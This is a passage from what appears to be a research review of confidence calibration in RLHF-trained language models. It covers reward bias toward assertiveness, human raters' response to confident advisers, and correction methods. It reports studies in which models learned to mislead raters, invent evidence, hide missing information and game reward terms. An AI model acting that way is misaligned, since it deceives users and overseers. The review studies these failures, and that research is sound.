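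Bereket and Leskovec calculated the bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to forecast real events. Under both the Brier and the log score, the division made the probabilities steadily worse and left accuracy roughly unchanged. They also derive the target that replaces the true probabilities in training. Each outcome's probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example above, this turns 0.7 into 0.90. Other spreads of rewards can flatten the probabilities instead, so the error isn't always overconfidence, though it was in their runs.

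A bonus for assertiveness makes this worse by adding b/(2λ) to the already distorted target. Answering factual questions should be less affected than forecasting as long as a group contains both right and wrong answers. But a model that gives the same answer every time has the same problem as the forecaster, because all its samples share one outcome. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) avoids this risk by subtracting only the average, on the grounds that dividing can magnify small differences in a Brier reward.

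A second problem with mixed rewards is that their components differ in scale. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a component that varies a lot can dominate a plain weighted sum even if the developer meant the others to matter. For example, reward-model scores that vary by several points within a group would outweigh a Brier score that varies by a few tenths.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward separately within the group before weighting and adding them. They point out that with two samples, ordinary GRPO treats total rewards of 0 and 1 the same as 0 and 2, although the second pair might differ on two goals instead of one. Their method did better than GRPO on most of their tests. When they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct mathematics and short answers, its accuracy on the AIME competition was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

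Normalizing the two rewards separately looks like a mistake when the assertiveness bonus b is small. Suppose a group gives the same answer every time, half with a confidence of 0.7 and half with 0.9, and the preference reward differs only by the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into 2, whether b is 0.2 or 0.002, so any work the developer did to reduce b is lost. The normalized calibration reward favors 0.9 by 2 if the answer is correct and 0.7 by 2 if it is wrong. With equal weights, the higher confidence therefore earns more total reward on average whenever the probability p that the answer is correct is above zero.

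The limit λ ≤ A + b doesn't apply to this method either. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, shows that two responses with the same weighted sum can receive different training signals under separate normalization. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes the method for still weighting rewards implicitly.

Skipping the division is also risky. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on a task where a model had to call software tools in a required format, 0% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may be why the format reward had too little influence. Dividing each reward by a fixed number, measured once over the whole data set, would put the rewards on similar scales without making the divisor depend on the outcome. This seems safer for calibration,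 but none of these papers tests it with a preference reward.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also applies the normalized rewards to different parts of the response, so that the correctness reward trains the reasoning and the calibration reward trains only the stated confidence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was about as accurate as with the correctness reward alone and 4.3% more accurate than with RLCR, while its ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128.

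The proposed explanation for the benefit is a proof that the two goals pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. But the proof treats confidence as an average over all the responses a model might give, which fits token probabilities better than a confidence score the model writes after one particular answer. The proof also describes the direction of an update, not the final optimum, so it doesn't contradict the result that RLCR rewards both accuracy and honesty.

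### Limiting calibration error instead of weighting it

Choosing λ by trial and error can be frustrating. When Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. It clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25. They conclude that a model tends to maximize whichever reward is easier, almost regardless of the weights. The same could happen with a preference reward, because sounding sure is much easier than being right.

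One alternative is to fix the acceptable amount of calibration error and let training find the weight. Sahoo sketches such a constraint but doesn't test it. The trained model's ECE may exceed the starting model's by no more than a tolerance δ. Training can enforce this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. Sahoo also sketches an ordinary penalty, likewise untested, but it uses the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is an improper scoring rule.

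The advantage of a constraint is that the developer doesn't need to know b. The multiplier can also adjust if the bonus changes during training as the model finds new ways to sound sure. But if the multiplier acts on the Brier score, the same conflict arises as before. With A = 1 and b = 0.2, the multiplier would have to reach 2 to limit the shift to 0.05, and the model could then increase its reward by making deliberate errors.

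A limit on ECE itself avoids this, because an honest attempt adds nothing to ECE, so a model gains no room under the limit by giving up. But a limit on ECE doesn't require confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so with the rising bonus, a model can collect at most b times the sum of its accuracy and the permitted ECE. It can collect all of that by stating the same confidence for every answer. The constraint would need a second condition, perhaps a minimum AUROC.

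Checking the limit also takes a lot of data. Even with 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the ECE of Sahoo's starting model ran from 0.075 to 0.126, which is too wide to test a tolerance of 0.01.

Constraints of this general kind work in language-model training. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit how often an agent's set of candidate answers misses the right one. It resets a threshold on held-out data after training, so the final guarantee doesn't depend on how well training went. A developer could do the same with stated confidence, and the adjustment after training would easily remove a constant shift such as b/(2λ).

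### Whether to trade off honesty about uncertainty at all

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, objects to weighting calibration against assertiveness at all. "Semantic reward collapse" is Parris's term for training that combines different complaints into one number. A rater may mark an answer down because it is false, because it is slow or because it admits doubt, and the model receives the same kind of signal each time. Parris wants admissions of uncertainty to count as "protected epistemic conduct", with a separate reward channel that training can't trade off against the others. The proposal is modeled on professional practice, where doctors refer uncertain diagnoses and pilots abandon doubtful landings without being penalized for not finishing the job.

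The derivations support part of this. Any bonus on confidence alone breaks properness, however small its weight, so exact honesty requires keeping the preference reward independent of c. How much this matters depends on the shape of the bonus. A linear bonus with b = 0.02 shifts confidence by only 0.01, which hardly justifies an absolute rule. But a flat bonus of even B = 0.01 makes the model claim certainty on every answer it considers more than 90% likely to be correct. Parris's case is much stronger for flat bonuses, particularly in medicine or engineering, where the difference between 91% and 99% can decide whether someone checks the answer.

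The proposal is less convincing as a training method. It replaces the single reward with a list of four, but each update can move the model in only one direction, so the method needs a way to choose that direction. Parris criticizes earlier multi-objective methods for putting off this choice but gives no rule for making it. Giving calibration absolute priority would bring back the blank answers with a confidence of 0. Calibration should therefore take priority only in setting the confidence a model states once it has chosen an answer, and the other rewards should determine which answer it chooses.

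Parris says that excessive hedging is also a fault and that uncertainty shouldn't take precedence over correctness. Parris presents the framework as an untested hypothesis, without experiments, and predicts, among other things, that separate channels would give lower ECE than a single combined reward. A fair test would have to tune λ in the combined reward, because beating a badly weighted sum would be weak evidence that the trade-off itself is the problem.

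## Rating stated confidence before and after the outcome is known

A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is right can respond only to how it reads. Any bonus for sounding sure then goes to right and wrong answers alike, which always moves the best stated confidence, c, away from the true chance of being right, p. Raters who know the outcome can treat confident mistakes differently from confident successes, but they may not do so in a way that rewards c = p.

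A rater who applies the Brier score before the outcome is known can only estimate the penalty. If the rater believes the answer has probability q of being right, the estimated penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence c equals q, so the model does best by matching the rater's belief. A rater who knows nothing about the subject and accepts the model's stated confidence has q = c, which makes the estimated penalty c(1 − c). This is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0 at 1, so a trusting rater would give the best score to a claim of certainty, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

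The same applies to settled facts that a rater doesn't look up. A rater who doesn't know what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and has no time to check, is as uncertain about it as about tomorrow's weather.

### Advisers whose mistakes come out

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how people judge a confident witness before and after learning of an error. Jarrett (2007) describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript with a witness who was either certain or unsure. They found the certain witness more credible, but if the transcript revealed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong, they found the unsure witness more credible.

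In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident one more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they believed the unsure one more. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants seem to have used them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney similarly concluded from later experiments that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match.

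*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) controlled participants' access to that evidence. Participants estimated people's weight from photographs, and a fictional adviser suggested a ten-pound range for each. The adviser stated a confidence of either 85% to 100% or 25% to 35%, and was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants then rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings when participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right.

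| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Another group in the second experiment never learned the true weights. Its members rated confident advisers at 3.54 and unsure ones at 3.20, and gave right and wrong advisers almost the same rating. On average, they moved their own estimates 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way toward an unsure adviser's.

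A third group could buy the information before each photograph for one lottery ticket, when the most they could win per photograph was two. They bought it 22% of the time overall, with participants who had an unsure adviser buying it in about 32% of rounds and those who had a confident adviser in about 13%. People therefore checked least when a mistake would have damaged the adviser most. A developer who relies on users to notice and report errors should expect to hear about confident mistakes less often than hedged ones.

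Showing raters a record of past results doesn't always lead them to prefer the better calibrated source. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number of them, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

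Sah and colleagues suspect that judging calibration took more effort here than in the witness experiments. That seems plausible, because one mistake by a witness who was "absolutely sure" is easy to notice, while comparing 24 probabilities with 24 outcomes takes arithmetic. Rating a language model is more like judging the stock advisers, because the model gives many answers and many of them deserve middling confidence.

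Choosing raters who think reflectively might help a little. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that such people saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Questions with a settled answer may well fall under that exception, since a reader expects an expert to know the answer.

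### What users learn from feedback

Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which players received answers from an AI agent called Marvin and could learn how well its wording indicated whether an answer was right. The questions were about the capitals of little-known countries. In each round, players either relied on Marvin's answer or said they would look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up. Half the answers were wrong, so players could not get a positive score by always relying on Marvin or always choosing to look the answer up.

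Three groups of 25 players played 50 rounds each, with feedback after every decision. For the first group, Marvin attached emphatic phrases to right answers and hedges to wrong ones. In the early rounds, players relied on 94% of emphatic answers and 7% of hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of emphatic answers and about 1% of hedged ones. Overall, they made the right decision 97% of the time.

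The other two groups saw five answers with misleading wording during the first 20 rounds, followed by 30 rounds with reliable wording. In one group, the five answers were wrong but emphatic, and players made the right decision 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and only 86% in the next 30. In the other group, the five answers were right but hedged, and players made the right decision 66% of the time at first and 98% later.

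Users recovered from early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence. The scoring may be part of the reason, because users lost a point for trusting a confident mistake but only missed gaining one by ignoring a correct hedged answer. The confident mistakes also made users less sure what hedges meant. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, versus 3% in a comparison group, even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

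The game made learning unusually easy because, in the reliable rounds, emphatic answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to screen out careless ones, which could have excluded some slow learners. Ordinary overconfidence is much harder to detect. Suppose an assistant claims 90% confidence in 20 answers and gets 16 of them right. A perfectly calibrated assistant would do that badly or worse 13% of the time, so a user wouldn't learn much from 20 rounds of feedback. A developer can pool thousands of answers to measure overconfidence that a single user can't detect.

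### Raters who can't check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training that relies on judges with little ability to verify answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two models, and another with a reward model based on judgments of such arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded a different model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

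Hired readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how much approval rose after RLHF, in percentage points, and how often people accepted wrong outputs, using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
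|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. A model can therefore learn to seem right without stating higher confidence or hedging less, and a calibration reward on c wouldn't prevent this.

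Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of examples contained too little information to determine the answer. Since neither could usually identify the right answer, training could improve little except persuasiveness.

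When they supplied the full passages and switched to Llama 3.1, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the added text, Llama 3.1 stayed near chance, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming runs.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say truncating text is common in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long articles.

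The critique is convincing about the size of the effect, which probably depends heavily on the missing text. But the reward model without a passage is a good example of a rater who can't know the outcome, and the results are what one would expect from training on such ratings. Chandna and colleagues gave the passages to both models at once, so it is unclear how much a better-informed reward model would help by itself. Wen and colleagues offer some evidence. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

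### Showing raters the consequences first

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings only after the rater has seen the results of the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. A simulated customer talks to a chatbot, decides what to buy, finds out whether the product is suitable and then rates the conversation.

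In the main experiments, the customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three options, but the customer couldn't. Some features were listed as "not specified", so an honest chatbot sometimes had to say it didn't know. Real utility was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the customer bought a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

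The training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, not from people. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two conversations it preferred. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while real utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a real utility of −0.71. At least 71% of its simulated customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. When the simulated customer saw the outcome of its purchase before rating, real utility was 0.18 and the average rating was 0.41.

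In one conversation, the customer needed a television that could play 3D films. The model trained on immediate ratings described all three options as 3D-capable, although the cheapest one's 3D capability was not specified. The model trained with hindsight reported that this information was missing and recommended another option. Training on immediate ratings had led the first model to hide missing information, which a calibration reward is meant to prevent.

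The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half of whom used each version. Both versions were trained with DPO using simulated customers, one on immediate ratings and the other with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
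|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, which is well within the margin of error. The second ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that people's ratings become more useful once they know the outcome. Whether training on people's own hindsight ratings works as well is untested.

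The main support for using simulated raters is a comparison on ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 participants. Llama-3.1-70B chose the same store as the human majority in all ten. That is better than chance, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

Raters with hindsight can also correct only for the mistakes that the outcome reveals. In another conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer received a suitable dishwasher, so the outcome did not reveal the mistake. The researchers call this partial hindsight and also tested a version in which the rater saw all the information.

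A chatbot has no incentive to mislead about a simulated outcome if the simulator ignores what the chatbot said, but the simulator can still be wrong. In the shopping task, the simulator could use the list of features, while for an open factual question it would have to rely on its own estimate of whether the answer is right. If it labels an answer right with probability q, a Brier reward based on those labels is highest on average when the chatbot's stated confidence c equals q. The chatbot would learn to state the simulator's confidence, including any overconfidence.

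### Why knowing the outcome isn't enough

Consider a rater who checks every answer and gives +c points if it is right and −c if it is wrong. This seems fair, since confident successes earn more and confident mistakes cost more. The expected rating is

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c

which rises with c whenever p is above 0.5. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.12 on average at a confidence of 0.6, and 0.20 at a confidence of 1. As with the absolute-difference penalty earlier, the model should therefore claim certainty about everything it is more likely than not to get right, and state a confidence of 0 about everything else.

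This rater's penalty for a wrong answer grows too slowly with confidence. It is twice as large at 100% confidence as at 50%, while the Brier penalty is four times as large, because c² rises from 0.25 to 1. The Brier score also gives diminishing returns for confidence in right answers, so raising confidence from 0.9 to 1 improves the score very little.

The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues worked under incentives of this kind. At 100% confidence, they earned $9 for a correct judgment and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75%, they earned $4 or $2, and at 50% they earned $2 either way. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect to earn $5 by guessing at 100% confidence, $3 by guessing at 75%, and $2 by honestly answering 50%. The researchers wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn that the stated confidences are not true probabilities.

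Raters might follow a better rule without being told to. In the first experiment by Sah and colleagues, confidence raised the rating of an adviser who was always right by 0.33 points and lowered the rating of one who was always wrong by 0.61. If the effect on an adviser who was sometimes right varied in proportion to how often they were right, confidence would raise ratings only for advisers who were right more than 65% of the time. That threshold is very close to the one under the Brier score, where stating 95% earns a better expected score than stating 30% if the adviser is right more than 62.5% of the time. Under the linear rule, the threshold is 50%. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 81%.

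However, no participant saw an adviser with a mixed record. The students in the stock experiments did, and they favored the overconfident adviser. The linear rule would also score that adviser higher if both advisers were right more than half the time. So people who know the outcome may not reward calibrated confidence unless they have an explicit scoring rule.

Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem. Suppose a rater who knows the outcome sees the same answer with two confidences, 0.7 and 0.9, and picks whichever is closer to the truth. The rater picks 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so with p = 0.6, the higher number wins 60% of the time. Preference training can amplify that majority, as in the earlier example, and the model could end up saying 0.9 almost every time. But 0.7 has the better expected Brier score, because choosing 0.9 instead loses four times as much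 when the answer is wrong as it gains when the answer is right. Comparisons don't capture this difference in size because they record only which answer the rater preferred.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained forecasting models on comparisons like these. A model wrote pairs of forecasts with different reasoning, and the researchers ranked each pair by distance from the actual outcome, then trained the model on the rankings with DPO. Accuracy improved by 7% to 10% for two models with 14 billion parameters. Forecasts with better reasoning rank higher more often, so the method can improve forecasts while pushing them toward extremes.

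Raters may also use the outcome to judge the forecaster's ability instead of scoring the forecast. Economists have studied what forecasters do in response. Suppose the consensus is that an economy will grow by 2%, a forecaster's private estimate is 6%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 4%. Clients who assume the forecast is honest will work out that the private estimate was 6%, and will later compare that number with actual growth. Since the forecaster expects growth of 4%, the forecaster benefits if clients believe the private estimate was 4%, which they will if the forecaster announces 3%.

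Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that forecasters who want to appear well informed move their forecasts toward the consensus if clients expect honesty. Once clients understand the incentive, this bias disappears but the forecasts become imprecise. In a contest where only the best forecaster wins, forecasters instead exaggerate their differences from one another. *Professional Advice* (2002) concludes that experts who want to appear well informed can credibly communicate which way their information points but not how strong it is, so their stated confidence would be the first part of their advice to become uninformative.

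Experiments give this theory some support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, participants who wanted to seem well informed often misreported what they knew, even when honest reporting could have been a stable strategy. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell their advice, and competition for customers made them more overconfident. Answers in preference data also compete for a rater's choice. A scoring rule avoids these problems because it fixes the reward for each forecast and outcome in advance, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's impression of ability.

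### Claims that resolve late or never

Waiting years to learn whether each forecast was right is impractical in training, so researchers usually ask models about the recent past. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers were already known but postdated its training data. The model saw news from before each outcome and gave a probability, which the researchers could score immediately. It matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec found can make forecasts overconfident.

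This removes the delay only for questions that resolve soon. A newer model's training data usually covers more of the recent past, so testing it requires more recent questions, and none of these can show whether its confidence about events 20 years away is justified.

Choosing questions because they have resolved can also bias the training data. Suppose each question asks whether a particular company will go bankrupt within five years, and 40% of the companies will, but only 8% do so in the first year. After that year, only the questions about those 8% have answers, and every answer is yes, so a model trained on them would learn to state 100%. The developer should instead choose questions whose deadline has passed, whether or not the event happened early.

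Outside forecasting, raters often discover some mistakes and miss others. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that prompt, clear feedback can reduce people's overconfidence, but everyday feedback tends to be patchy, late and biased. Suppose a share p of answers are right, and raters discover only a share k of the wrong ones before rating and treat the rest as right. They will count a share 1 − k(1 − p) of answers as right, and a Brier reward will teach the model to state that number as its confidence. With p = 0.6 and half the mistakes discovered, the model learns to say 80%. The distortion is worse if confident mistakes are less likely to be discovered, as the experiments with paid feedback suggest.

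Discarding unresolved answers from the calibration reward avoids this error but gives the preference reward more relative weight, because it still applies to every answer. When every answer is resolved, a bonus of b × c raises the best stated confidence from p to p + b/(2λ). If only a share s of answers is resolved and the model can't tell which ones, the average weight of the Brier score falls to sλ and the shift grows to b/(2sλ). With b = 0.2, λ = 1 and a quarter of answers resolved, the shift is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The developer can restore the original balance by multiplying both A and λ by four on the resolved answers.

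That remedy fails if the model can recognize claims that nobody will check, such as what would have happened if a war had ended differently. Only the preference reward applies to those claims, so the model gets the highest reward by claiming certainty. Honest confidence learned on questions with known answers would have to carry over to them. The experiment by Wu and colleagues offers limited support for this. After training on mathematics alone, their model became better calibrated on obscure facts but remained badly overconfident.

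## Training methods that correct or separate the preference reward

Raters don't reliably reward calibrated confidence, so researchers have changed how training uses their ratings. Some correct the reward model. Others add a confidence term to the preference objective, or use one reward for the answer and another for the confidence stated with it. Most of these methods lower expected calibration error (ECE), but sometimes only by lowering confidence on all answers. Several also include terms that favor a stated confidence of 0 or 1 over one that equals the probability of being correct (c = p).

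### PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO

Leng and colleagues offer two corrections for the reward models' preference for high confidence numbers. The first, PPO-M, starts with an ordinary reward model and a set of preference comparisons. They make two copies of each answer, attach a random high confidence score to one and a random low score to the other, and train the reward model further on this loss:

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

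The first term trains the reward model to score an answer that raters chose higher when it comes with the high number, and the second trains it to score an answer that they rejected higher when it comes with the low number. PPO then uses the corrected reward model, as in the third run described earlier, where some prompts asked for a confidence score.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It deletes the confidence number from the response, scores what is left, and compares this score, s, with a running average of past scores, m. The reward is

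s + 2(s − m)(c − 0.5)

If the average score is 1 and an answer scores 1.5, its reward is 2 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence. An answer that scores below average gets a higher reward when its confidence is low.

The table shows Llama-3-8B's average results over the six data sets described earlier when it answers immediately. MT-Bench (80 multi-turn questions) and Arena-Hard (500 technical prompts) test general chat ability.

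| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.5% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54.1% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 | 53.8% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54.4% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53.6% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Both corrections lowered ECE with little or no loss of accuracy or chat ability, but AUROC barely differed from that of ordinary PPO. Average confidence, again estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, was about 0.95 after ordinary PPO, 0.92 after PPO-M and 0.87 after PPO-C. So the corrections mostly lowered the model's stated confidence, without making it a better guide to which answers were right. With Mistral-7B, average ECE was 0.40 after ordinary PPO and 0.33 after PPO-M, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52. Much of the overconfidence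 also remained. After PPO-M, 12% of Llama 3's immediate answers to school mathematics questions were correct, but its average stated confidence was still about 0.96.

CDPO, the version for DPO, adds the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss. Leng and colleagues started with a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO and trained it further on their calibration data. CDPO lowered average ECE for immediate answers from 0.40 to 0.26 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. Ordinary DPO on the same data, without confidence scores, lowered ECE to 0.32 but left AUROC at 0.54. More than half of the drop in ECE may therefore come from the extra training data, whereas the better AUROC seems to come from CDPO's added loss. Accuracy was 56.4% with both kinds of extra training, and CDPO did best on Arena-Hard, with 15.9 against 14.3. CDPO was worse calibrated on the science exams, with an ECE of 0.10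 against 0.01 for ordinary DPO.

### Preferred answers are not always right

PPO-M and CDPO need no answer key, because they treat the answer that raters chose as right and the other as wrong. To see what this teaches, take a group of answers that the reward model can't tell apart, and suppose raters chose a share q of them. Let g be the extra score that the reward model gives these answers when the attached number is high instead of low. The average loss is

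−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g)

which is lowest at g = ln(q/(1 − q)). The high number therefore earns more whenever q is above one half.

But q is the chance of beating a rival answer, which can be far from p. On an easy question, both answers may be right, but the reward model still learns to favor a low number for the losing answer. On a hard question, both may be wrong, but the reward model learns to favor a high number for the better-written one.

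The raters' bias also remains. If flat wording wins 54.5% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, g for the flat version is 0.18, equal to the original bonus. PPO-M can remove a general preference for high confidence scores but still leave a preference for high scores next to assertive text.

Leng and colleagues keep only pairs in which the chosen answer scored much higher than the rejected one, which should make the chosen answers correct more often. Their main comparisons don't include a reward model trained on verified answers, so it is hard to tell how much error remains.

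Correct labels would not fully solve the problem either. If q equaled p, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would still get a reward 0.41 higher with a high score than with a low one, because of the weakness of pairwise comparisons described earlier. Drawing the high scores at random from a range reduces this problem slightly, since the loss does not train the reward model to favor 10 over 7.

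PPO-C depends on preferences in a different way, by comparing each score with an average over all prompts. But a preference reward has no natural zero, so if a reward model scored every answer to one prompt 5 points higher, PPO-C would reward full confidence in all of those answers, right or wrong.

### Removing a "hedging" direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They give it answers in the same hedged and flat versions they used in their tests. For each version, they record the model's final-layer activations, the numbers from which it computes the score. They average the difference between the hedged and flat activations to get a direction. When the model later scores a response, they subtract the part of the model's activations along this direction.

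In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so removing the average difference makes the average score gap between hedged and flat wording exactly zero on the sentences used to find the direction. This means the average b for that hedge is also zero. Individual gaps can still favor either wording, and in the experiment they favored the appropriate one. After the change, all five reward models preferred the flat answer on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged answer where they had not.

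The side effects were small. Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark was 70.1% both before and after the correction. To test the change on ordinary responses, Fein and colleagues took cases where the original and corrected reward models disagreed and asked GPT-5.1 to rate how much uncertainty each response expressed. The responses that the corrected models preferred expressed significantly more uncertainty.

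Subtracting too much of a direction can make results worse. The researchers found this in their test with "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, where they computed a direction for each label and varied how much of it they subtracted. The table shows how the amount subtracted changed the correlation between each reward model's preferred label and its accuracy.

| Reward model | No removal | Half | Full | One and a half times |
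|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model and cut it by more than half for both Llama models. The Llama models' preferences among the labels already contained information about correctness, and full removal discarded much of it. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose how much to remove for each reward model.

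Even perfectly removing the direction would only make the reward model neutral about hedges, so a calibration reward would still be needed to teach a language model when to hedge. Under the earlier formulas, neutrality is the right target because the best stated confidence returns to p when b is zero. But Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with a corrected reward model, and a language model could produce hedges during training that the removed direction doesn't cover.

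### Adding a confidence term to the preference objective

In *When to Trust LLMs*, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) first tried a single reward model that scored answers on whether their confidence matched their quality. They labeled its training data much as PPO-M does, typically using 0.9 for high confidence and 0.1 for low. Llama-2-7B's ECE improved, but its accuracy fell. They suspect the model learned to give poor answers with low confidence, which count as a good match. PPO-M is less prone to this problem because it starts with a reward model that already prefers good answers.

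Their main method, CONQORD, keeps a reward model for quality, trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons, and adds a second term. For response i, the second term sums over the other responses j:

Σ (cᵢ − cⱼ)(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)

where Q is the quality score. A response gains when it is both better and more confident than another, or both worse and less confident. The total reward is Q plus 0.4 times this sum.

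CONQORD lowered ECE for all four models on both of its test sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.34 to 0.02 for Mistral-7B, but only from 0.59 to 0.49 for Llama-2-13B. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 42% to 37%.

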